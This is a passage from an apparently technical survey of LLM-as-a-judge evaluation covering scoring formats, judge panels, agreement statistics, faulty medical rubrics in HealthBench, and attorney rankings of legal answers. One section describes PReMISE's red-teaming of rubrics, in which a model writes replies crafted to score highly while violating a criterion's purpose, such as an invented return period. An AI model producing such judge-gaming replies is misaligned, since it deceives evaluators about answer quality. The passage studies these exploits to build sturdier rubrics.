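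Yes/no labels have a clearer disadvantage when a team uses scores to pick the best of several outputs. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers, about four for each request. When the judges gave a single accept/reject verdict, the top score was tied for 77% to 78% of requests, so chance decided which answer to keep. A scale of 0 to 100 reduced this to between 40% and 47%. The judges mostly used multiples of five, so the scale's 101 values carried only about as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels. Gondara and colleagues recommend a scale of 1 to 5 or 0 to 100 for picking the best output, but they detected no difference between the formats when they trained models on the selected answers. They also tested yes/no labels only as a single verdict on the whole answer, and a rubric with several yes/no criteria would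 produce far fewer ties.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) reports a larger effect, but the evidence is weaker. Converting verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1 to yes/no changed the ranking of judges so much that its correlation with the original ranking was 0.03. But the conversion counted every 0.5 as correct, which favored the judges that gave 0.5 most often. Asking those judges for a yes or no directly might have produced a different ranking.

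Adding levels to a scale doesn't reliably make a judge agree more with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six models score 150 items on three scales. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on 0 to 10, though the best scale varied by task. Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, so the number of available levels can't explain the difference. The study didn't test yes/no labels. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 points. The coarse scales detected only strong deviations, and two judges agreed only moderately on the fine scales, but all four scales led to the same overall conclusions.

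To settle the dispute, researchers would need people and judges to label the same outputs with both yes/no labels and grades, with every grade described. Until then, the choice depends on the use. Yes/no labels suit monitoring, because an alert needs a count of failures. Grades are more useful for picking the best output or tracking progress on something that still fails.

Husain and Shankar propose adding up several yes/no checks as a compromise for tracking progress. The team lists the facts the kettle reply should contain instead of rating its completeness from 1 to 5. The table shows three successive versions of the assistant.

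| Check | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms a full refund | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives five working days | no | yes | yes |
| Says the customer can keep the kettle | no | no | yes |
| Facts correct | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A single pass/fail label for "all facts correct" would be fail, fail, pass for the three versions, which hides the improvement in version 2. The sum shows that improvement, and the rows show which fact changed. But the sum weights all facts equally, so a reply with a false date scores the same as one that omits the kettle. The method also works poorly for qualities such as warmth, which are hard to break into facts.

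### One call for each criterion

Autorubric's separate calls should keep one quality from affecting the verdict on another, but Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test them against a single call with the whole rubric. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, where they ran four judges on four scoring tasks. Scoring each trait in its own call agreed with people better than a single overall score in 11 of the 16 combinations of judge and task. For summaries, the overall score did better with three of the four judges.

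That comparison changes the number of scores as well as the number of calls. Hong and colleagues' method, described below, puts 20 checklist items in one prompt, and it agreed with people better than the separate calls did in all 16 combinations. The method had other advantages over the separate calls, but the result shows that a judge can give useful verdicts on many items at once.

Separate calls also keep the judge from seeing how criteria relate to each other. One RiceChem question has a criterion worth two points for fully explaining a relationship and another worth one point for partially explaining it. On the partial criterion, the judge matched the teaching assistants on only 5 of 32 answers, because it gave credit where they hadn't. On a similar criterion in another question, it matched them on 14 of 31, the second-lowest accuracy of the 27 criteria. The assistants probably treated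 "full" and "partial" as alternatives, but a judge that sees only the partial criterion can reasonably mark it as met for a full explanation. The team could rewrite the criterion as "explains part of the relationship but not all of it", or use one criterion with three ordered labels: none, partial and full.

Separate calls also cost more. The 5,586 verdicts on ResearcherBench's long reports cost $130 in total, at about 4 cents each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.7 cents each with Gemini-3-Flash.

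### Shuffled options and balanced examples

Some judges favour an option because of its place in the list, so Autorubric changes the order of the options for each item and takes the score from the value attached to the chosen label. Position also affects pairwise comparisons. When Gondara and colleagues had the judge Nemotron compare four answers in pairs, it favoured the first-listed answer in 67.5% of cases, against 25% expected by chance.

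Worked examples show the judge how people applied a criterion. If nine of ten examples are marked "met", the judge may learn to answer "met" whatever the reply contains, so Autorubric picks examples evenly across the verdicts. Balanced examples matter for monitoring because a judge that assumes the usual failure rate is less likely to notice when the rate rises.

On RiceChem, five examples per criterion raised the judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. With the examples, 54 wrong verdicts became right and 32 right ones became wrong. In a separate run, going from five examples to 20 raised accuracy only from 80.0% to 80.8%. An older, much smaller model that other researchers had trained on RiceChem's own marks reached 86.8%. None of these runs compared balanced examples with unbalanced ones, so they support using examples but don't show whether balancing them helps.

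Rao and Callison-Burch also removed settings one at a time on 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations. The table gives the exact match over all six criteria, then the change in percentage points.

| Setting | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: shuffling, three examples, one judge | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Without examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
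| Three or five copies of the judge | at most +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |

The choice of model matters far more than any setting. Autorubric ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain many of the smaller differences. LLaMA's accuracy on the yes/no criterion rose from 41% to 69% with option shuffling off, even though a yes/no question has no list of options to shuffle.

### Several judges

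Taking the majority vote of several judges should reduce random errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and the team pays three times as much as it would for one judge.

Copies of one model come close to that second case. In the CHARM-100 runs, they agreed with one another on 86% to 98% of verdicts and, as the table shows, helped little. A panel of three different models agreed on only 62%, but two of them were much weaker than Gemini-3-Flash and could outvote it. The panel's exact match was 57.1%, against 60.4% for Gemini-3-Flash alone, though its overall scores were slightly closer to the reference scores, with a typical error of 0.200 instead of 0.213. A panel is more promising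 when its members are about equally good and make different mistakes, but these experiments didn't test such a panel.

Autorubric can combine judges' yes/no votes by simple majority, by a majority weighted by judge, by unanimity, or by accepting a single vote. For ordered labels it averages the values, and for unordered ones it takes the most common label. If one vote is enough to flag a wrong refund date, the panel misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, while requiring unanimity does the reverse. A company could reasonably accept one vote to flag a legal threat but require a majority to flag clumsy formatting.

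### Reporting agreement

Autorubric reports agreement for each criterion, and the RiceChem results show that a pooled figure can hide wide variation between criteria. Kappa was about 0.59 over all 27 criteria, but it ranged from −0.39 to 0.93 for individual criteria. On one criterion that nearly all the students met, the judge was right 93% of the time, but kappa was 0.

For ordered labels, Autorubric uses quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Confusing "very satisfied" with "somewhat satisfied" counts as 1, and confusing it with "very dissatisfied", three steps away, counts as 9. This explains how naturalness could have a weighted kappa of 0.72 with only 58% exact matches. Factual accuracy had an ordinary kappa of 0.64, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the judge was better at naturalness.

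Agreement between judges is also worth reporting. On ResearcherBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, and Gemini-3-Flash was more lenient in 452 of those. OpenAI's research agent scored 0.62 with one judge and 0.77 with the other on the same reports and rubric. A team that replaces its judge model could see a similar shift in its measured failure rate even if the product hasn't changed. The team should run both judges on the same traces before comparing the new figures with the old.

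### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

All these settings assume that the judge bases its verdict on the reply. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, questioned this by trying to predict verdicts without the reply. They had four small models reply to HealthBench's medical conversations, and a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, marked about 43,000 criteria as met or unmet. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on the text of the criteria and the judge's verdicts, without showing it the conversations or replies.

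On criteria held back from training, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "met" and on "unmet" verdicts) ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers. Guessing would give 0.50. The classifier also did better than chance on a smaller set of rubrics for research questions. Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the wording of a rubric contains information about the verdict.

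An innocent explanation is that some criteria are met more often than others, so a classifier that learned which ones are hard would predict even a perfect judge's verdicts. The human marks in RiceChem show that this effect can be large. The share of students who met a criterion ranged from 15% to 93%. Someone who guessed the more common verdict for each criterion, without reading any answers, would match about 71% of the teaching assistants' marks, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.69.

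The classifier did better than that, but HealthBench gives it more clues because some criteria describe faults, which most answers presumably avoid. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in the criteria that the judge marked as unmet, as expected if the judge was correctly finding those faults absent. The classifier's success alone is therefore weak evidence against the judge. A stronger test would be to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts and see whether it predicts those equally well.

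Bagaria and colleagues recognised the problem and tested the judge directly. Another model wrote two answers for each of 493 criteria, one to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge got both right in 38% of pairs, got both wrong in 18%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the other 44%. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce 25%, 25% and 50%. The difficulty of the criteria can't explain this, because both answers in a pair are judged on the same criterion. Some answers may not have satisfied or violated their criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected them.

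They also reversed the meaning of criteria and kept the answers the same. The judge changed its verdict for only 17% of one model's answers and 32% of another's. This test is less convincing because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics". In most cases where the verdict stayed the same, the judge had marked both versions as unmet.

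The paired answers show that this judge's verdicts often did not reflect the content of the answers. But the judge is a small model from 2024, and the result may not apply to stronger ones. A team can run the same check on its own judge by taking sound replies, changing only the refund date and counting how often the verdict changes.

### Fixing the rubric and requiring quotations

RULERS, a method from Hong and colleagues, aims to make the judge follow the rubric and base its scores on the text. A model first turns the written rubric into a checklist of 20 items, each scored 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. The software uses the same checklist for every text, so the judge doesn't reinterpret the rubric each time. The judge must support its scores with exact quotations, and the software checks that each one appears in the sentence cited. Finally, a formula fitted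 to 200 human-scored texts converts the results to the human scale, which corrects for a judge that is too strict or too lenient.

In one example, a student urges readers to join a programme called the Seagoing Cowboys. The judge gives 2 for a clear position and quotes "I think that you should defineatly join". It gives 1 for explaining how the evidence supports that position. The checklist results become four trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, which the formula turns into a final mark of 4, the same as the human mark.

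RULERS had the highest agreement with human scores in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and judge. On a set of argumentative essays, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, its weighted kappa was 0.71. Asking the same model for one overall score gave 0.46, and the best of the other methods reached 0.56. All four judge models date from 2024.

Part of the gain comes from the formula. When Hong and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to the overall scores, agreement on the essays rose from 0.46 to 0.54, which left a gap of 0.17 that they attribute to the structured scoring. But the formula for RULERS also uses essay length, and the one for the overall scores doesn't. If graders tend to give longer essays higher marks, length could account for some of the gap.

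The separate contributions of the fixed checklist and the quotations are uncertain. On the essays, removing either one lowered agreement from 0.71 to 0.68. Removing any of the three parts lowered agreement on all four tasks, but only one of the 12 drops was larger than twice its standard error, and that one came from removing part of the conversion to the human scale.

Quotations are still useful for auditing, because a reviewer can check a verdict without searching the whole text. The software confirms only that the quoted words appear in the text, so someone has to decide whether they support the verdict. A quotation also can't prove that something is missing. If the kettle reply never tells the customer to keep the kettle, the judge has nothing to quote, and the reviewer has to read the whole reply.

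## Medical rubrics: faults in criteria written by physicians

Poor criteria limit how well a judge can grade. Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test set, so most are probably medically sound, but a sound medical statement can still make a poor test item. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) looked for faulty criteria in three medical test sets and measured how much one fault, bundling, changes the scores.

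### HealthBench's criteria and scores

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, most of which came from language models. The median conversation has 11 criteria. One criterion gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another subtracts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used these rubrics in *Does the Citation Matter?* to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria they applied were penalties.

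*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case about haemophilia, a disorder in which blood doesn't clot properly. A clinician has a patient who is bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure keeps falling even after a dose of the missing clotting factor. The AI assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but gave no specific dose and didn't tell the clinician to call for help.

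| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the clinician to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | no | 0 |
| Fails to tell the clinician to call for emergency help | −10 | yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluids to restore blood pressure | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | no | 0 |

score = (7 − 10) / (10 + 7 + 8) = −0.12

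Ravichandran and colleagues raise a negative score like this one to 0. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own scoring code and applies this floor only to a model's average over all conversations, so a harmful reply lowers the average more than a useless one does.

The standard judge is GPT-4.1, which grades each criterion in a separate call. Its instructions, which Flathers and colleagues reprint, are to mark a criterion with several requirements as met only if the reply meets all of them, unless the criterion merely lists examples. The reply above therefore earned no points for recommending clotting factor without a dose.

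Agnoli and colleagues found that, on 3,000 verdicts, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (macro-F1 of 0.71 versus 0.68). Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "unmet" verdicts and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The result depends as much on how consistent the physicians were as on how well the judge performed. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had judged the same reply on the same criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them.

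Rewriting the criteria would probably remove little of this disagreement, because the choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times higher when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Fixing those problems in the conversations might therefore help, but they explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement was specific to the individual case.

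### HealthBench Professional and the price of length

HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, consists of 525 cases in which a model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Physicians wrote 1,135 criteria for these cases, only about two per case, so a fault in one criterion can change the score for a whole conversation.

Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and HealthBench Professional corrects for this. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

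adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

A reply of 4,000 characters loses about 6 points out of 100. With extended reasoning turned off, the penalty lowers Claude Opus 5 from 67.9 to 57.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 62.4 to 59.1, which reverses their order. These deductions imply average replies of about 5,500 characters for Claude and 3,100 for GPT. The ranking therefore depends on the penalty for each extra character, which the test's designers chose.

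A high score shows that a model's replies meet the physicians' criteria, not that they help patients. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI research often treats human opinions as the truth even when better evidence exists, which makes it hard to recognise a model that outperforms every human expert. They want training and testing to draw much more on real patients' outcomes after treatment.

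### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) is a taxonomy of faults in rubrics, developed by the same kind of qualitative coding that Husain and Shankar apply to traces. Three experts wrote free-form critiques of rubrics, GPT-5.2 proposed categories based on the critiques, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds until they found no new kinds of fault in further rubrics. The 85 rubrics came from general, coding, creative writing and research tasks.

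The current version has nine categories. The examples below are invented and belong to a rubric for replies to a patient with a cold who asks whether antibiotics will help and when to see a doctor.

| Category | Fault | Faulty criterion | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | The wording depends on the grader's taste | "Explains the illness well" | "Says that a virus causes colds" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact without a reference | "Gives the correct recovery time" | "Says that most colds clear up within two weeks" |
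| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements | "Advises against antibiotics, recommends rest and says when to see a doctor" | Write three criteria |
| Missing criteria | No item covers something the user asked for | Nothing about when to see a doctor | Add "Tells the patient to see a doctor if breathing becomes difficult" |
| Rigid | The item demands one form where others would do | "Uses the words 'antibiotics are ineffective against viruses'" | "Says in any wording that antibiotics won't help" |
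| Redundant criteria | Two items score the same behaviour | "Advises against antibiotics" and "Says not to take antibiotics" | Keep one |
| Hackability | A reply can earn the points without being useful | "Lists at least ten tips" | "Recommends rest or fluids" |
| Misaligned | The item tests the wrong thing or assumes something false | "Explains how to get an antibiotic prescription" | Delete it |
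| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh essential ones | 8 points for a friendly tone, 2 for advice on antibiotics | Swap the points |

Subjective, ungrounded and non-atomic criteria can make graders disagree about the same reply. The other six faults can persist even when graders agree perfectly, because the graders may all be rewarding the wrong thing.

The two haemophilia criteria about calling for help together distinguish early advice, late advice and none. A reply that gives the advice early gets 10 points, one that first gives it in the fifth sentence gets 0, and one that never gives it loses 10. The criteria can look redundant because a reply that omits the advice is marked down under both. Under RIFT's test, however, neither is redundant, because removing either would change what the rubric measures.

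Dixit and Hosseini used an earlier version of RIFT with eight categories. This version combines "misaligned" and "rigid" into one category, has no category for weighting, and includes "low signal", for rubrics that give similar scores to replies of very different quality. Three people applied it, with an average agreement (kappa) of 0.64. They found "misaligned or rigid" in 63% of the human-written rubrics and 20% of the model-written ones.

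### Damaging good rubrics on purpose

Qi and colleagues damaged 60 expert-written rubrics for office and programming tasks to test whether measurements can identify a fault. For eight of the nine categories, they applied the fault to about half the criteria in each rubric, usually by having a language model rewrite them. They also made lighter and heavier versions for 15 of the rubrics, for a total of 720 variants. They tested the ninth category, weighting, separately because it changes the points, not the text.

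They then computed 17 signals for each rubric, such as the number of criteria, their relevance to the task and how much they overlapped. A simple classifier using these signals correctly identified the type of damage 75.0% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen in training. A frontier model asked directly to identify it was right 56.7% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The classifier used how the signals changed from those of the undamaged original. A team inspecting its own rubric wouldn't have an undamaged version to compare against, so 75% probably overstates how well the method would work on a rubric that was faulty from the start. Each test rubric also had only one kind of damage, whereas real rubrics can have several milder faults at once.

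When Qi and colleagues merged criteria, the average relevance of a criterion went up, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. A team that tried to improve its rubrics by raising average relevance would therefore encourage bundling.

One of the most informative signals was the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each member of a panel says whether a criterion is essential. If *N* is the size of the panel and *n* the number who call it essential, then

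content validity ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if every rater calls the criterion essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if none do. Suppose five raters judge three criteria from the cold rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Raters who call it essential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that antibiotics won't help | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Recommends rest | 5 | 2 of 5 | −0.2 |

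These points are in the opposite order to the ratios. A reply that only recommends rest scores 0.5, while one that only answers the question about antibiotics scores 0.2. The wording of each criterion is fine, so someone who reads the criteria without the points won't notice the fault. When Qi and colleagues moved points from essential to inessential criteria, 16 of their 17 signals didn't respond.

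They also compared points with ratios in the undamaged rubrics. Twelve of the 60 had the same ratio for every criterion, which left nothing to compare. In 10 of the remaining 48, less essential criteria tended to carry more points. On average, the experts' points correlated only weakly with the ratios (about 0.2).

That finding needs caution because GPT-5.5 simulated all five panel members. For a review of emergency heart cases, they included a cardiologist, a paramedic and a documentation auditor. An expert who gives many points to a criterion that GPT-5.5 rated optional may be drawing on knowledge the model lacks. Tests with models from Anthropic and Google confirmed that the ratio falls when criteria become hackable, rigid or misaligned, but nobody checked the weights against a human panel. The ten rubrics are good candidates for review, though some of them may be right.

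Zheng and colleagues avoid choosing weights in ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical test set, by giving each case 30 equally weighted yes/no criteria. But an average over all 30 can make a reply with little medical content look adequate. The models they tested met 60% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and disclaimers, and only 39% of the criteria specific to the case. Their main score gives no credit to replies that meet fewer than 10 criteria.

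They chose 10 because physicians' own replies to 285 of the cases met an average of 10.2 criteria, only about a third of those that physicians had written. The best model met 52%, although a language model graded its replies while physicians graded the physicians' replies. One likely reason for the gap is that these rubrics require more than a competent doctor would normally write, which favours models that write at length.

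### Splitting bundled criteria

About a third of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, 372 of them, are bundles marked by the phrase "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". In September 2026, Dixit and Hosseini reported how splitting these bundles affects scores. They made each part a separate criterion with an equal share of the points, and kept the replies, the judge and the rest of the rubric the same.

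For an item with four parts, the arithmetic works like this.

| Bundled item | Parts that apply to the reply | Points before splitting | Points after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 for at least one of four | 1 | +10 | +2.5 |
| +10 for all of four | 3 | 0 | +7.5 |
| −10 for at least one of four | 1 | −10 | −2.5 |
| −10 for all of four | 3 | 0 | −7.5 |

If only some of a criterion's four parts apply to a response, splitting the criterion into one item per part changes the score. The score falls if the criterion rewards "at least one of" the parts and rises if it rewards "all of" them. For penalties, these effects are reversed. The score stays the same if all four parts apply or none do.

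In conversations with an "at least one of" item, splitting that item lowered the average score of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's replies by 8.4 points out of 100 when the same model was the judge, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 judged the same replies. Splitting "all of" items raised scores on the affected conversations by 18.9 points. The changes over the whole test set were smaller because many conversations have no such item. Splitting "at least one of" items lowered the overall average by 3.1 to 6.0 points, and splitting "all of" items raised it by 2.7 points.

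Dixit and Hosseini take the opposite directions of the shifts as evidence that the rubric's structure causes them, and not a more lenient judge. A more lenient judge would raise both kinds of score. But if the judge treats the parts consistently, the directions follow from arithmetic, so the experiment is more informative about the size of the shifts. The size depends on how often a reply meets some parts and misses others. Of 219 "at least one of" items that they could break into parts, 52 had exactly one part met, the case in which splitting makes the most difference.

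They also used the same two judges to compare six models on 512 conversations that all six had answered. The table shows average scores with every bundle split.

| Model | Original, Qwen3.8 27B as judge | After splitting | Change | Change with GLM-5.3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.2 | 51.7 | −2.5 | −2.2 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.3 | 51.2 | −2.1 | −1.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.5 | 44.6 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
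| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.6 | 43.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5 | 40.8 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5 | 39.6 | −1.9 | −0.6 |

Splitting lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so the ranking stayed the same under both judges. The ranking can change when models score closer together. In a comparison with a seventh model on 313 conversations, two models 0.3 points apart changed places under one judge. A developer choosing between clearly different models can probably ignore the bundled criteria. A team with an alert at a fixed score should set the threshold again after changing the rubric, because a shift of two or three points could matter.

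The other two test sets show that the effect of splitting bundles depends on the rubric. In MentalHealthBench, 53% of the "at least one of" items are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. Splitting MentalHealthBench's bundles raised scores in seven of eight combinations of model and judge, by up to 1.8 points. In LiveMedBench, every change was below one point. Replies met exactly one part of an "at least one of" item only about 10% of the time, though the software used to find bundles in this set made many mistakes.

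### Bundles that the physician intended

Splitting criteria shows that the scoring rule matters, but not which rule is right. Suppose a criterion gives 10 points for recommending at least one of four suitable drugs. A reply that recommends one of them meets the patient's need, but it earns only 2.5 points if the criterion is split equally into four. To earn full marks, a reply would have to recommend all four drugs, and that could be dangerous.

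An "all of" item can be deliberate too. The haemophilia criterion, worth 8 points, requires clotting factor and a specific dose. The reply recommended clotting factor without a dose, so splitting the points equally would give it 4 and raise its score from −0.12 to 0.04. But the clinician had already given clotting factor, so recommending it without a dose added little, and the physician who wrote the criterion may have been right to give no partial credit. However, if a criterion requires four unrelated side effects, a reply that names three probably deserves some credit.

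Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a bundle may be what its author intended, and they leave the choice of rule to future work with clinicians. They still recommend splitting bundled requirements into separate items and dividing the points among them. This is good advice for independent requirements, but it would damage criteria that list acceptable alternatives.

A team can get most of the benefit without changing what the physician meant by having the judge give a separate verdict on each part of the criterion. Ordinary software then combines the verdicts by the physician's rule, which may require any one part, require all of them, or award a share of the points for each. The separate verdicts also show which part the reply missed, which is usually worth the extra cost when monitoring failures.

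### Finding faulty criteria with an LLM judge

Dixit and Hosseini also had five language models check HealthBench Professional's criteria for the faults RIFT lists. The table compares the share that GPT-5.4 flagged with the share that a majority of the five models flagged.

| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Majority of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% | 16.4% |
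| Non-atomic | 29.6% | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% | 20.6% |

The models agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the category. They agreed much more on whether a reply met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. Because agreement on faults was so low, the percentages in the table are rough indications at best, and no physician checked them.

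The share of whole rubrics that were "low signal" also varied widely, from 12% to 90% depending on the model. GPT-5.4 found a missing criterion in 97.7% of conversations. That figure doesn't help a team decide which rubrics to repair, because each conversation has only about two criteria and a careful reader could probably think of a third for nearly all of them.

GLM-5.3 Flash flagged only 96 of the 372 items with an explicit "at least one of" or "all of", even though bundles should be easier to identify. It may have missed the rest, or it may have reasonably treated a list of alternatives as a single requirement. A text search finds all 372 with very little compute, and a physician can then say which ones are deliberate. Qi and colleagues compared an LLM judge with expert labels on 50 rubrics and found other gaps. The judge did well on subjective language but didn't correctly identify any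 hackable rubrics.

Dixit and Hosseini measured the effect on scores only for bundling, so it is also unclear how much the other faults matter. A rubric full of "subjective" criteria might still rank models correctly. Testing this would require repairing the criteria and regrading the replies.

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, use a shorter list of checks for general rubrics that apply to many different requests. Three models vote on whether each criterion

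- measures a single behaviour,
- has scoring conditions that don't contradict each other,
- can be judged from the request, the reply and any supplied context,
- describes high and low scores concretely enough to apply, and
- makes clear when it applies.

These checks overlap with RIFT on bundling, vague wording and missing references. They also cover contradictions and unclear scope, which have no category of their own in RIFT. Each check covers only one criterion at a time, so the checks can't detect a missing criterion, a duplicate or misplaced weights.

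To test how hackable a rubric is, PReMISE has one model write replies designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. Another model decides whether each high-scoring reply is a real exploit. Roy and colleagues give an example similar to the kettle reply, in which a judge told to reward helpful, factual and clear answers may give a high score to a fluent answer that invents a 60-day return period. Across rubrics from six methods, 30% to 52% of attacks succeeded. The rubrics that resisted attacks best also had the lowest agreement between judges, so high agreement does not protect against exploits.

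Roy and colleagues then rewrote their own rubrics, for example by stating what a judge should not reward or by capping the score when a reply lacks something essential. This cut the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed agreement between judges. The success rates are approximate, because when people checked a sample of the exploits, only 73% were confirmed by a majority of the checkers.

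## Legal tasks and RubricBench: when a rubric helps a judge

Two studies seem to disagree about whether a rubric helps a judge, mostly because they used different kinds of answers and compared different things. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys ordered legal answers by quality much better when they compared two answers than when they scored each one with a rubric. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges chose the better of two answers much more often when they had a rubric written by people.

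### Attorneys rank answers to 30 legal tasks

The legal tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private test set built by Harvey, a legal AI company. They include finding the clauses in a contract that a change of ownership would trigger, and preparing questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. The rubrics award points for required content, structure and style, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

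Yang and colleagues needed answers with a known order of quality, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels. Its instructions included a profile of six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. They set all six to the same level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and left the rest of the instructions unchanged. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience considered the resulting differences realistic. The differences were also subtle, as GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones in 69 of 100 comparisons, and good ones to intermediate ones in 67 of 100.

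Fifty-one attorneys with a median of 10 years of experience took part. For each task, an attorney received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in three pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, with about 17 attorneys per task using each method.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
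| Individual comparisons won by the higher level (a tied rubric score counts as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks where the pooled results put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 57% | 97% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which measures how closely two orderings match. For each task, Yang and colleagues ranked the three levels by their average rubric score, or by a strength estimated from how often each level won its comparisons. If *d* is the difference between a level's intended rank and its measured rank, then for three levels

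rank correlation = 1 − (sum of *d*²) / 4

The correct order gives 1, swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and the reverse order gives −1. Random orders average 0, so the rubrics' 0.150 is not much better than chance.

The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 overstates how much the methods differ on a single judgment. If 17 attorneys each favour the higher level 67% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each favours it 54% of the time. Pooling therefore turned a moderate advantage per judgment into a nearly perfect ranking. A team with one expert comparing each pair should expect that expert to favour the higher level closer to 67% of the time.

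### Why the rubric scores barely differed

Most criteria didn't separate excellent answers from intermediate ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the points the two earned on the same criterion, 75.4% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent answer earned more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned completeness. The intermediate answers probably contained much of the required content already, so deeper analysis of it earned few extra points.

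Penalties caused a further problem when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. Its average positive points rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones. But its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, which left net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Better answers were longer, which gave the judge more text to find faults in, and the rubrics deducted points each time a fault occurred. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored excellent answers above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions from the attorneys' scores raised the share only from 57% to 63%.

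Length also helped the pairwise method. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the answer from the higher level was longer. To test this effect, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent answer but had Claude rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had previously been shorter. The share of these pairs in which the attorneys chose the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

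Suppose being longer adds *L* to the excellent answer's win rate, being shorter subtracts the same amount, and all other differences add *Q*:

50% + *Q* + *L* = 70.3%

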